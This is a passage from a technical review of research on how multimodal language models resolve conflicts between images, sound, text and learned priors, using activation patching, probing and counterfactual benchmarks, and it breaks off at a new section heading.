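Position changed the influence of a photograph by 11 to 16 points and that of a written sentence by 32 to 59 points. Experiments with rendered text may therefore exaggerate how unstable models are with ordinary pictures. But Li, Wang and colleagues found substantial order effects with natural images too, so the instability doesn't come from rendered text alone.

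Results from one style of rendering may not apply to other images of text. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same material as text or as an image, with no conflicting input. Changing the font alone could shift accuracy by up to 38 points. On questions about scientific papers, all five models tested did better with images of the original pages than with plain text. Lee, Yoon and Kim found that recolouring a whole passage or its background changed the gap little, but highlighting the answer changed it much more.

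### How stable weights can give unstable answers

The other reply comes from the reliability account. A model with fixed weights can still change which source it follows if a source's position affects how strongly that source supports its answer.

A model's preference can reverse with the order of its inputs even when the weights on the text and the image stay the same. Suppose each source is stronger when it comes second. In the log-odds used earlier, where positive numbers favour the text, the text contributes 3 in first place and 4 in second, and the image contributes −3 in first place and −4 in second. Both weights are 1 and there is no prior. With the text first, the total is 3 − 4 = −1, which gives the image's answer a 73% chance. With the image first, the total is 4 − 3 = 1, which gives the text's answer a 73% chance.

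There is good evidence that an image's position in the prompt can affect how well a model uses it, even when the inputs don't conflict. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (Gupta and Gandelsman, 2026) reports that three models were 6 to 26 points less accurate when the image came after the question and options instead of before them. In *Where the Image Sits* (Zhang, 2026), moving only the image from the beginning of the prompt to the end changed 41.0% of the answers and lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 52.2%, averaged over seven models and six datasets.

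But in the conflict tests, both sources came before the question. When Zhang moved the image from the beginning to just before the question, only 4.2% of answers changed and accuracy stayed at about 71%. So the large losses don't show that order changed the strength of the evidence in the experiments by Lee, Yoon and Kim or by Li, Wang and colleagues.

Li, Wang and colleagues ran a control that seems to count against this reply, but its accuracy scores were too high to show clearly how strongly the image supported its answer. When the text was unrelated to the question, moving the attachment last changed accuracy by only −2.1 to +5.8 points. Accuracy was already between 82% and 99%, and near the top of the scale, even a large increase in the image's support raises it only slightly. For example, if that support rises from 3 to 5 in log-odds, accuracy with unrelated text rises only from 95%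 to 99%. If a passage supports a conflicting answer with log-odds of 4, the same increase would raise the chance that the model gives the image's answer from 27% to 73%.

### A measurement that would separate the explanations

To find out whether order changes the evidence or the weights, researchers need to measure each source's strength in the position it will have during the conflict. They could pair the image with an unrelated passage, and the passage with an unrelated image, and run both pairs in both orders. Running two unrelated sources in each order would give the prior for that order. Each run should record log-odds, because strength can change a lot while accuracy barely changes.

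Researchers would then fit the weights on conflicts with the image first and use them to predict the log-odds on new conflicts with the text first. Barua and colleagues couldn't test this because their prompts always put the image before the passage. Li, Wang and colleagues tested both orders and included unrelated text, but not unrelated images or recordings. For commercial models that don't return probabilities, researchers could estimate reliability as Xie and Alanwar did, from the errors a model makes when only one source is informative, but they would again need a separate estimate for each position.

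If the same weights predict the model's answers in both orders, the reversals come from changes in the strength of the evidence, and the model's weighting of its inputs is stable. If the model favours the later source by a consistent amount more than the weights predict, it also has a position bias, which one extra term could describe. The preference would be unstable in the stronger sense only if the prediction errors followed no such pattern and changed again when researchers reworded the question.

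## Whether the overruled evidence reaches the model, and where it loses

A vision-language model may call a blue banana yellow for either of two reasons. The image encoder may have passed on too little information about the colour, so the model fell back on its prior that bananas are yellow. Or the information may have reached the language model, which answered "yellow" anyway. Researchers call the first a failure of perception and the second a failure of arbitration, or use. A better encoder would fix only the failure of perception.

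Accuracy can't distinguish the two, because both produce the answer "yellow". The evidence strengths that Barua and colleagues measured can't either, because weak evidence from an image could mean that the encoder lost the relevant detail or that the language model made poor use of a good encoding.

### The case for poor perception

In the usual three-part design, the language model receives only what the encoder and projector pass on. If an encoder gives almost the same vectors to a distant red traffic light and a distant green one, nothing later in the model can tell them apart.

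In *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues call this the field's usual explanation. They credit Tong and colleagues, and Wu and Xie, with showing in 2024 that encoders discard fine detail such as precise textures and small objects. Developers responded by improving the encoders. Some, including Tong and colleagues in Cambrian-1, combined several encoders that pick up different details. Some later projects train a single encoder both to interpret images and to generate them.

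Li and colleagues object that poor perception can't explain the opposite error, in which a model follows the image when it shouldn't. They showed a model a watermelon with a red rind, told it to ignore the image, and asked what colour the outside of a watermelon is. It answered "red", so the colour must have reached the model. This is a good reason to look beyond the encoder when the error is about colour, but not for other errors, because the same encoder could transmit a large red surface well and the number of an animal's legs badly.

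### Rebuilding the image from the model's internal state

Li and colleagues tried to reconstruct the image from the language model's internal state to find out what image information survives there. They used three small models, Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3.5-4B, with their weights frozen. They took the vectors at the image positions after each model's last layer, and a six-layer network translated them into the only input for an image generator.

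The test pictures showed animals with the wrong number of legs. All three models answered nearly every question about these pictures incorrectly. Two people then counted the legs in the reconstructions and found the altered number in 97.8% of them for Gemma and Qwen3.5, and in 93.4% for Qwen2.5-VL.

Li and colleagues trained the generator and the translating network only on ordinary photographs, because a generator trained on altered animals might have learned to add extra legs by itself. This training gave the generator a prior for normal animals, so it would probably have drawn a dog with four legs if the vectors had lost the fifth. A fifth leg in its output is therefore more convincing evidence that the vectors kept it.

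Smaller tests of altered colours, sizes and weights (shown by a balance scale), with 50 pictures each, gave similar results. Between 92% and 98% of the reconstructions kept the alteration. Fine textures came out poorly, as expected from the earlier work on encoders.

The vectors after the last layer depend on those in earlier layers, so the information about the legs must have been present at the image positions in every layer. But the model produces its answer from the last position in the prompt, and the reconstructions can't show whether the information reached that position.

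Drawing five legs also doesn't require counting them. A photocopier can reproduce a picture of a five-legged dog without representing the number five. The image positions may preserve the shape and place of each leg, so that the language model still has to compute the number. If it can't, the failure isn't in the encoder, but the model hasn't overruled a count of five either, because it never computed one.

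### Colour in correct and incorrect answers

Colour is a better test, because a model can name it without counting or inferring anything. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on the recoloured objects from Visual CounterFact. On 4% to 42% of the pictures, depending on the model, the usual colour beat the one shown.

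If poor perception caused these errors, the models should have encoded the colour less strongly when they answered incorrectly. The researchers measured the distance between each model's internal states for the altered picture and for the original. The average distance for correct answers was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the average for incorrect ones. The difference was statistically significant in four models, and in three of these the distance was larger for incorrect answers.

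A large distance shows that the two states differ, but not necessarily in colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues therefore trained probes to classify the visual attribute from the internal state. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored above 0.86 a tenth of the way through every model and above 0.99 by the middle. Their confidence was almost the same on pictures the model got right and those it got wrong. The researchers concede that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test, since both the distance and the probes may reflect features that accompany the colour rather than the colour itself.

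Their other main finding is that, across seven models, the average gap between the two answers' scores at the last layer predicted how often the model followed the image, with a correlation of 0.85. This finding is weaker than it looks, because they counted a model as following the image when the image's answer had the higher score at that layer, so the gap and the result largely measure the same thing.

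### How activation patching works

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it by changing an internal value and checking if the answer changes.

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues applied the method to five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. For each recoloured picture, such as a blue strawberry, they used the two questions described earlier, about the object's colour "here" and the colour it "usually" has. They ran the model on the "here" question and saved the output of every attention head at the last position. Then they ran it on the "usually" question and replaced a single head's output with the saved one. If the answer moved from red towards blue, that head carried information that affected the choice.

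Let Δ be the model's score for the usual colour minus its score for the colour shown. The restoration score of a component is

R = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_source − Δ_target)

The source run supplies the saved value, and the target run receives it. Suppose Δ is 4 for the "usually" question, so the model answers red, and −6 for the "here" question, so it answers blue. If patching one head from the "here" run into the "usually" run lowers Δ from 4 to 1, the restoration score is (1 − 4) / (−6 − 4) = 0.3. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect on Δ, and a score of 1 means it reproduced the whole difference between the two questions. In this example, the answer changes to blue when the score exceeds 0.4, because Δ is then negative.

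The researchers patched in both directions. Most heads scored close to zero, and only 2.5% to 4.8% stood out. Those that stood out included both heads that pushed the answer towards the source run's answer and heads that pushed it away.

Patching shows that a head can change an answer, but not that the model needs it. To test that, the researchers removed all the heads of the first kind together, between 8 and 24 per model, by setting their outputs to zero at the last position. These are the shares of answers that changed (in %):

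| Model | Answers from the prior | Answers from the image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0 | 7.5 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9 | 0.8 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7 | 1.7 |

Without a few attention heads, the models mostly could no longer answer that strawberries are usually red, but they could still identify the one in the image as blue. A repeat with implausible scenes from WHOOPS! showed the same pattern with smaller effects (38% to 59% against 4% to 14%), although it had only 17 to 33 usable items per model.

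Only a few of these heads, all in late layers, directly raised or lowered the scores of the two colours. The others affected what information reached the last position. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, they did this by shifting attention between the image and the text.

### What the prompts asked for

In these experiments, the prior gives the right answer to the "usually" question, so the failure that Lietzow and colleagues set out to explain is the image overriding knowledge, the reverse of the blue banana case. The models answered 92% to 96% of the "usually" questions correctly when the picture had the normal colour, but only 18% to 56% when it was recoloured.

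The researchers conclude that the model answers from the image by default and that answering from the prior requires extra processing. But the heads might instead pass along the instruction to answer about strawberries in general. The source and target runs had the same picture and differed only in the question, so the method would also select heads with that role. Without them, the model would answer the simpler question about the strawberry in the picture.

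Lietzow and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the asymmetry. When they kept the question the same and changed the picture, removing the heads they had identified changed 2% to 41% of the answers that came from the image. This is below the 68% to 96% for answers from the prior, but the upper end is far above 7.5%. They propose pairing each question with each picture to look for heads that matter more in a conflict than the separate effects of question and picture would predict.

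### Editing the object that contradicts the prior

Vankadaru and DuTell studied eleven open models for the opposite failure, in which the prior overrides the image. One of their pictures shows a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder, where the prior favors a parrot. They measured the margin, the model's score for the answer the image supports minus its score for the answer the prior favors.

They first tested which part of the picture supports the answer that matches the image. Blurring only the contradicting object, such as the eagle, lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91 on average, depending on the model. In ten of the eleven models, blurring the object, adding noise to it and removing its colour each lowered the margin more than doing the same to the rest of the picture. Removing the colour from an equally large area elsewhere changed the margin by at most 0.13. Similarly, when Ortu and colleagues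 deleted the image tokens that certain attention heads relied on, the models' answers moved back towards common knowledge.

Perception matters here. In the four models tested, shrinking the object to half its size lowered the margin by 0.60 to 1.08. Restoring just the object in a heavily blurred picture raised the share of answers that followed the image by 10 to 35 percentage points.

When the picture was already clear, sharpening the object or raising its contrast didn't make any of nine models follow the image more often, and enlarging it didn't raise the margin in the three models tested. Poor visibility therefore doesn't seem to explain most overrides on clear pictures. An encoder could still misrepresent a large, sharp object, and these edits wouldn't correct that.

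On a set of yes/no questions about natural photographs, however, removing the object's colour had about the same effect as removing the colour from everything else. The models' prior on those questions was mostly a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" rather than knowledge about an object.

### When the evidence reaches the answer position

To follow the evidence through the network, Vankadaru and DuTell made a grey copy of each picture, which weakened the support for the image's answer. They ran a model on the original picture, but replaced the model's internal states in one of eight bands of layers with those from the grey copy. They did this separately for the image positions and for the last position, where the model forms its answer. If a replacement lowered the margin as much as the grey picture did, the evidence was at those positions in that band.

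In the early layers, only replacements at the image positions had an effect. In the late layers, most of the effect came from replacements at the last position. The two effects had to be equal somewhere in between, because the evidence enters at the image positions and the answer comes out at the last one. In all eleven models, this point was in the second half of the network, between 53% and 74% of the way through.

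This also helps to reconcile two patching results that seem to disagree. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues inserted states from a normally coloured picture into a run with the recoloured one. Replacing the states at every position switched 60% to 84% of the answers to the usual colour, but replacing only the last position switched 0% to 1%. Lietzow and colleagues also patched only the last position but found large effects, mainly in the second half of the network. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues probably patched at a depth where the colour had not yet reached the last position, since replacing the image positions alone had almost the full effect in most of their models.

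Vankadaru and DuTell found that the evidence crossed at about the same depth when the image agreed with the prior, so an override doesn't require a special route that operates only in conflicts. However, they measured the crossing only on pictures where removing the colour lowered the margin by at least 0.5. If a model had failed to register the object, removing its colour would have made little difference, and they would have excluded the picture. The result therefore describes how evidence travels when it has an effect, and can't be used to estimate how often evidence fails to affect the model.

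They then selected the 20 heads in each model that added most to the score of the image's answer. Removing these heads reversed 4% to 25% of the answers that had followed the image in every type of model except Gemma 3, or seven of the eight. So answers from the image also depend partly on particular heads, and the "default" that Lietzow and colleagues describe is not simply what remains when nothing intervenes.

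Vankadaru and DuTell strengthened these heads by tripling how far each one's output departed from its average. This corrected the model's answer on only 12% to 33% of the pictures where it had followed the prior, which suggests that overrides don't happen only because the heads are slightly too weak. Strengthening these heads worked better than strengthening random ones in eight of the nine models tested, but in only five on ViLP pictures.

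The low recovery rate could have several causes. Tripling a head's departure from its average does little if the head received almost no evidence about the object. The evidence may also travel through other heads, or the prior may be too strong for a threefold increase to overcome. The experiment shows that evidence was available in up to a third of the overrides, but it does not establish what caused the others.

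### Conflicts between an image and a caption

The conflicting sources can also both be inputs. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired pictures with false captions and asked four models to report either what was in the image or what the caption said. This tests whether a model can select the source it was told to use.

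When given a false caption, Qwen2.5-VL named the object in the image 91.7% of the time on Pascal VOC, a collection of ordinary photographs, but only 31.4% of the time on CIFAR-100. When the models erred, they usually gave the other source's answer.

On Pascal VOC, probes could identify both the object in the image and the object in the caption after the early layers of every model, and in the last layers they could tell almost perfectly whether the two agreed. The models therefore had access to both answers and to the fact that they conflicted. But Qwen2.5-VL did well on Pascal VOC. Poor perception may explain some of its errors on CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 pixels across.

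Hua and colleagues then measured how prominent each source was in the model's internal states. They grouped the states by similarity, without using labels. The image was more prominent if the states grouped by the object it showed, and the caption was more prominent if they grouped by caption. On CIFAR-100, Qwen2.5-VL's states always grouped by caption, even when the question was about the image. On Pascal VOC, they grouped by whichever source the question asked about. Across all models, datasets and questions, the relative prominence of the requested source correlated with accuracy at 0.94.

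They measured this in the last layer, where the state already reflects the answer the model is about to give, so the correlation doesn't show that prominence causes the answer. Changing individual heads gave better evidence. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy (in %) when Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of one head by ten:

| Head | CIFAR-10, asked about the image | Pascal VOC, asked about the image | Pascal VOC, asked about the caption |
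|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | 34.5 | 91.7 | 86.0 |
| "Router" head | 44.5 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| "Image promotion" head | 47.5 | 96.3 | 55.0 |
| "Caption promotion" head | 24.8 | 73.5 | 96.3 |

The promotion heads favoured one source regardless of the question, while the router head favoured whichever source the question was about. The router head's behaviour supports the view that the fault lies in selecting evidence. But none of the three changes raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 50%, so strengthening a single head again recovered only part of the missing accuracy.

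### Combining facts that a model can recognise

A model may also recognise each piece of evidence but fail to combine the pieces. *Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou et al., 2025) tested this with short logic puzzles. A typical puzzle gives the fact "Bob is curious" and the rule "Curious people are purple", and asks what follows. The rules were always text, but each fact could be a sentence, a spoken recording or a simple diagram.

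The four models had their highest average accuracy, 98.7%, when each modality contained a different fact that was enough by itself to answer the question. Repeating the same fact in all three modalities gave 90.7%, 5.7 points lower than giving it as text alone. Splitting a chain of reasoning across the modalities lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points compared with single-modality puzzles.

The models could recognise the facts in every modality and could reason well from text. Asking them to identify the facts first and then reason from them restored much of the lost accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is integration rather than perception.

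The puzzles' design favours that conclusion, because they use plain diagrams and clear synthetic speech to make perception easy. They therefore can't show how often perception fails with cluttered photographs or noisy recordings. But the errors persist even with most of the perceptual difficulty removed.

### Sound against text

Audio-language models, which take sound and text, show the clearest reversals. In one example from *Beyond Text Following*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired a recording of a continuous alarm with the description "The sound is not constant". They asked five models whether the sound was constant, once with both the recording and the description and once with the recording alone, keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

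In each run, the researchers compared the scores of the answer the sound supported and the answer the text supported. They counted a reversal when the sound's answer scored higher without the text but lower with it. Reversals occurred on 64.1% of the conflicting items. The models followed the text on about 80% of these items, so roughly four fifths of the cases where they followed the text were reversals.

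The share of errors that poor perception could explain depends on the task (averages over the five models, in %):

| Task | Accuracy, sound alone | Accuracy with conflicting text | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about sounds | 85.0 | 18.2 | 69.3 |
| Identifying a scene | 75.9 | 14.4 | 73.1 |
| Recognising emotion in speech | 48.9 | 5.0 | 56.6 |
| Speech with a false transcript | 96.5 | 34.4 | 57.5 |

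Poor perception explains very little of the models' failure with a false transcript, because they were almost always right from the speech alone. When identifying emotion, they were wrong about half the time even without any text. The reversal rate for emotion can be higher than the accuracy with sound alone because the reversal rate compares only two answers. A model may rank the right emotion above the one in the text but rank a third emotion above both.

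*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) supports the same conclusion for clear speech. The four models it tested answered 77% to 97% of questions correctly from sound alone, but followed the text when the two conflicted. The paper attributes this to how the language model weighs the two sources rather than how well it understands the sound.

Gao and colleagues also used activation patching. They selected cases where the model answered correctly from the sound alone but switched to a wrong answer when given misleading text. They then copied the model's internal state at the last position from the sound-only run into the run with the misleading text. This restored the right answer in 81% of cases on average. Copying the states at the sound's positions never restored it, which they take as a sign that the fault is not in perception.

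The zero was probably unavoidable, because the recording comes before the text in the prompt, and each position in a standard language model receives information only from earlier ones. The states at the sound's positions would then be identical in both runs, so copying them would change nothing, however well the model perceived the sound. Copying the state at the last position is also partly guaranteed to succeed in the late layers, because by then that state largely determines the answer.

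Probes provided better evidence. In one model, on a scene identification task, probes trained and tested on the same run identified the sound's answer from the late states about 89% of the time in either run. A probe trained on one run and tested on the other was right only 9% of the time. The internal state still contained the sound's answer, but the text had changed how the state represented it.

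### Which attributes and which models

The case that models perceive the overruled evidence but fail to use it is strongest for attributes they can read directly from a clear input, such as the colour of a large object or the words in clean speech. For these attributes, models often encode the right answer internally but output a different one. The case that models fail to perceive the evidence is strongest for small or blurred objects, fine texture and the emotion in a voice.

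Counting and weight fit neither explanation well. Li and colleagues tested six models with up to nine billion parameters on altered pictures and on sentences that stated the same altered facts. A model passed an item only if it favoured the altered answer when told to use only the evidence, and the usual answer when told to ignore it. These are the average pass rates (in %):

| Altered attribute | Picture | Sentence |
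|---|---|---|
| Colour | 32.8 | 49.1 |
| Place and time | 20.8 | 50.0 |
| Count | 2.8 | 60.4 |
| Weight | 0.5 | 29.2 |

An overly strong prior doesn't seem to be the only reason the models failed on counts, because when a sentence stated the number, they could follow or ignore it on request for 60% of the items. The reconstructions show that the extra legs were still present at the image positions, so the models most likely couldn't turn them into a number. Training on pictures with altered places and times also supports this. It taught the models to follow or ignore a picture on request, and raised the pass rate for colour to nearly 80%, but hardly changed the rate for weight.

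Across all attributes, the models were almost equally good at ignoring a picture (68.9%) and ignoring a sentence (69.5%). They were much worse at following a picture (45.7%) than at following a sentence (73.9%). Part of that gap is unavoidable, because the sentence states its answer outright.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that larger models make fewer colour errors. The error rate fell from 25% to 4% between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL, and from 42% to 13% between a smaller and a larger InternVL2. When the larger models still made errors, they had again encoded the picture's colour about as strongly as when they answered correctly.

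All these internal experiments used open models. Vankadaru and DuTell also tested three commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, but could only change the picture. These models gave the answer supported by the original picture 83% to 91% of the time when it was cropped to the contradicting object, and 30% to 51% of the time when it was cropped to a random area of the same size. They evidently rely on the object too, but the crops can't show whether their remaining errors come from failing to perceive the object or failing to use what they perceived.

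## Whether language is the cause

According to the view that language dominates, the language model causes reliance on both the supplied text and the prior. If the supplied text were the only cause, models should stop failing when the prompt contains only a neutral question. If they still fail, the cause could be knowledge learned from text or habits learned from pictures, sound or demonstrations of movement.

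### Counting what a picture shows

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things to show, for example, three-legged birds, Adidas logos with a fourth stripe and game boards with a missing row. They then asked models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures they averaged 17%, and 76% of their answers matched the unaltered version.

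That average combines very different tasks. The models got 2% of the animal questions right and 51% of the questions about optical illusions. But the illusion questions were yes/no, so guessing would have given 50%. Over the six tasks other than illusions, the average was 11%.

Some of the pictures were also hard to read. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, so a model could fail on some of them just because it counts badly. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by keeping most of the counts small. Each of its 554 pairs has an ordinary picture and an altered one, such as a parrot with two legs and the same parrot with four. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, chose from four possible answers. They averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%.

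The human scores are based on majority votes among 25 people per picture, all of whom had passed a qualifying test in which six of the ten pictures were altered. The scores show that the pictures are clear, but not how often one unprepared person would make a mistake.

On altered pictures, 77% of the models' wrong answers were the usual count. If errors had been spread evenly across each question's three wrong options, only a third would have been the usual count. The models made similar errors when they had to write the number themselves, so the options don't explain the pattern.

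Difficulty with counting still contributed to the errors. Accuracy on altered pictures was 69% when the right answer was two, but only 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not decline this way, presumably because a model can get those right by giving the usual count, without counting. Models also gave the usual count far more often when a part was missing (64% to 67% of answers) than when there were extra parts (22% to 36%).

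The kind of subject also mattered. Models gave the usual count for 73% of the altered bugs but only 9% of the altered buildings, possibly because insects have a fixed number of legs, while the number of chimneys on a cottage varies.

No text in these tests supported the wrong answer, so deference to supplied text can't explain the errors.

### What triggers the usual count

Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the subject's name in each question with a general term, so that "this parrot" became "this animal". This hardly changed the models' accuracy or how often they gave the usual count. The models had probably already recognised the parrot in the picture, so the name added no information.

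Blurring makes the subject itself harder to recognise. When the researchers kept the counted parts sharp and blurred everything else, accuracy rose slightly. Three other changes had effects of about the same size (average change on altered pictures, in percentage points):

| Change | Accuracy | Answers giving the usual count |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the counted parts (16 models) | +4.3 | −4.8 |
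| Warning that some pictures are altered (16 models) | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Letting the model reason before answering (4 models) | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Increasing attention to the counted parts (14 models) | +3.3 | −4.0 |

The gain from attention is an upper bound because the researchers tried 12 settings and kept the best one for each model. The problem resembles the attention imbalance between text and images, except that here the models give too little attention to part of a picture.

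None of these changes came close to solving the problem. With the warning, the models still averaged only 53.8%, while people did equally well with and without it.

The test with names shows only that the picture is enough to trigger the usual count. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude from it that the knowledge must come from the vision side, but a model could recognise a parrot by sight and then recall a fact about parrots that it had learned from text.

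Blurring may also help for a simpler reason, since the sharp areas show the model what to count. Vo and colleagues found a larger effect when they removed the backgrounds from their pictures. Accuracy rose by 21 points to 38%, and the share of expected answers fell from 76% to 35%. They take this as evidence that the background prompts the expected answer, but the same objection applies, because removing the background also isolates the object that the model has to examine.

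Vo and colleagues found small gains from prompts too. Telling models to use only what was visible raised accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to check their answers raised it by 2.7. On a subset of the questions, models that reason before answering became more accurate as their reasoning got longer, up to about 40%, and then less accurate. Models may write more when a question is harder, so this doesn't show that long reasoning causes errors.

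The effect of model size is inconsistent. Vo and colleagues found that the larger Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL models gave the expected answer more often than the smaller ones, and suggest that models with more knowledge are more biased. In *CounterCount*, accuracy on altered pictures rose with size in most families (the newer Qwen models and Gemma 4) but fell in Gemma 3. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures (96.9%) but scored 47.5% on altered ones, below the open models Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%).

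### Whether the language model supplies the wrong count

Vo and colleagues blame the language model for overriding what the image encoder detects. They tested a version of LLaVA-OneVision with a very small language model (0.5 billion parameters) on mammals with four or five legs. A probe using the encoder's output could distinguish the two 95% of the time. The full model was right only 50% of the time, because it answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals.

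But the model also struggled with plain shapes. It could tell four rectangles from five only 66% of the time, while a probe on the encoder's output was right 99% of the time. Rectangles have no usual number to recall, so part of the model's trouble must be with counting. The image reconstructions described earlier also suggest that a model can preserve an extra leg without counting it.

Vo and colleagues also tested the models on invented grids, which the models couldn't have memorised. Each cell contained circles or tally marks, and the number of marks rose steadily from the edge to the centre, except in one cell that was changed to break the pattern. The five leading models answered 22% of the questions about that cell correctly, and 56% of their errors gave the number that would have fitted the pattern, so an expectation can also come from the picture itself. However, neighbouring cells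 often contain that number, so a model that looked at the wrong cell would often make the same error.

Training can greatly reduce these errors even in a large model. Molmo-72B, whose developers trained it to count and point at objects, scored 36% across the seven tasks and gave the expected answer 24% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is about the same size, scored 14% and gave the expected answer 68% of the time. The two models differ in other ways, but the comparison shows that a large language model does not make these errors inevitable.

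The counting results fit both remaining explanations. Nearly every parrot in the training pictures has two legs, so recognising a parrot and answering "two" is a shortcut that would work during training. A language model that had learned about parrots from text would give the same answer. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need facts that appeared only in a model's training text or only in its training pictures.

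### Sound against picture

Tests that set sound against picture also avoid misleading text in the prompt. *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi et al., 2026) tested 15 models on more than 3,300 puzzles that combine video, sound, still images and text. Some puzzles spread the necessary evidence over several inputs, and in others the inputs contradict each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the models, at 73%, compared with 89% for people. The best open model, Qwen3-Omni, scored 44%. The Gemini models may have had an advantage because an earlier Gemini model helped to write the puzzles.

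Mukherjee and colleagues attribute 86% to 95% of the failures in ten models to following one input and ignoring the others. In the puzzles with contradictions, the design partly explains this high share, because when the video supports the right answer and the soundtrack supports a wrong one, the most obvious way to fail is to follow the soundtrack.

They also report that conflicts between only sound and video are the hardest, because no third source can settle the disagreement. These conflicts were the hardest for eight of the 15 models, including all five Gemini models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 65% of them, 86% of those that added a still image and 90% of those in the highest tier, which involves all four kinds of input. Qwen3-Omni did worst in the highest tier, with scores of 37%, 78% and 16% respectively. The tiers use different puzzles, so these scores don't isolate the effect of adding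 another input.

In the hardest type of puzzle, a video shows what caused an event, while a voice confidently gives a different cause. The ten models solved 5.5% of these on average. They solved 61.6% of another type, in which the speaker gives a warning such as "the ruler shown is illustrative only" and a still image helps settle the conflict.

The misleading source in the harder puzzle is speech, which is still language. These conflicts therefore show that typed text is not the only cause, but the cause could still be a general tendency to rely on statements made in words.

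Mukherjee and colleagues also found that three models gave roughly 90% of their attention to text. That text was mainly the question and formatting, so the figure isn't evidence that the models followed false text. The dominant input depended on the type of puzzle rather than on the model, a pattern that a fixed preference for language would not produce.

Two papers from a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, report tests that used a simpler question. *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs* tested whether VideoLLaMA 2-7B-AV, a model for video and sound, could tell if a soundtrack matched a video. Three versions of the model, each trained differently to align sound and video over time, all scored close to chance. Stronger alignment training changed which answer a version tended to give but did not make it better at recognising mismatches.

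In these papers, "prior dominance" means that the model gives an answer it already favours, mostly ignoring both the sound and the picture. This differs from recalling a fact, such as how many legs a parrot has. The preference for one answer might come from the language model, but further training changed it, which suggests that the training data also contributes.

*Prior Dominance in Audio-Visual LLMs* places this commitment at about layer 25 in all the versions, using the logit lens, which reads off the answer a model would give if it stopped at a particular layer. The paper also identifies 21 attention heads in layers 15 to 18 that affect how the model handles conflicts, and concludes that the model detects a conflict early but later overwrites it. The order of the layers is weak evidence for this, because heads that affect an answer normally come before the layer where the answer becomes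 visible, whether or not they have detected a conflict.

### Words written inside a picture

A word in a picture reaches the model through its image encoder. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) recounts that in 2021 Goh and colleagues attached handwritten labels to objects and found that CLIP identified each object as the thing named on its label.

CLIP only matches pictures with descriptions and has no language model to write answers, so the usual language-based explanation can't account for this error. Later research, also described in *Not What You Asked For*, traced it to attention heads in the last layers of CLIP's image encoder. The image encoder itself can evidently learn to give written words too much weight. One plausible reason is that captions often repeat the words on a sign or package, so reading those words is an easy way to match a picture with its caption.

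Researchers can partly separate a model's reading of words from its recognition of objects. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) credits Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau with showing this in 2022.

Many vision-language models use an encoder trained the way CLIP was, and they can inherit the problem. *Not What You Asked For* cites a benchmark on which misleading words in images lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that changing the parts of the encoder that respond most to written words made several vision-language models substantially more accurate on such images. The language model itself was not changed, so at least some of the fault was in the encoder.

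Recent commercial models make the same kind of mistake. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed seven models a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" written on it and told them to name the animal they saw. Six of the seven, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered "dog" in all 50 trials, in both English and Chinese. The seventh, Grok 4 Fast, answered "cat" 12 times in English and never in Chinese.

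Repeating one drawing 50 times shows that the models' answers are consistent, but it doesn't show that they usually make this mistake. The drawing had little detail, and the researchers suppressed step-by-step reasoning. In a milder test that used pictures of fruit with partly swapped labels, the labels changed the models' choices only modestly.

Even a correct word can make answers worse. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name above each picture, such as "Adidas" above a shoe with four stripes, average accuracy fell from 17% to 13%. The name may have strengthened the expectation of three stripes. If the picture alone had not already made the brand obvious, the name could have done this in a way that the test with parrots would miss.

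Models often follow the meaning of a word written in an image over the appearance of an object, which gives some support to the idea that language is the cause. But CLIP shows the same preference without a pretrained language model, and the work on its encoder suggests that the preference comes from how the image encoder was trained.

### Robot policies that follow the scene

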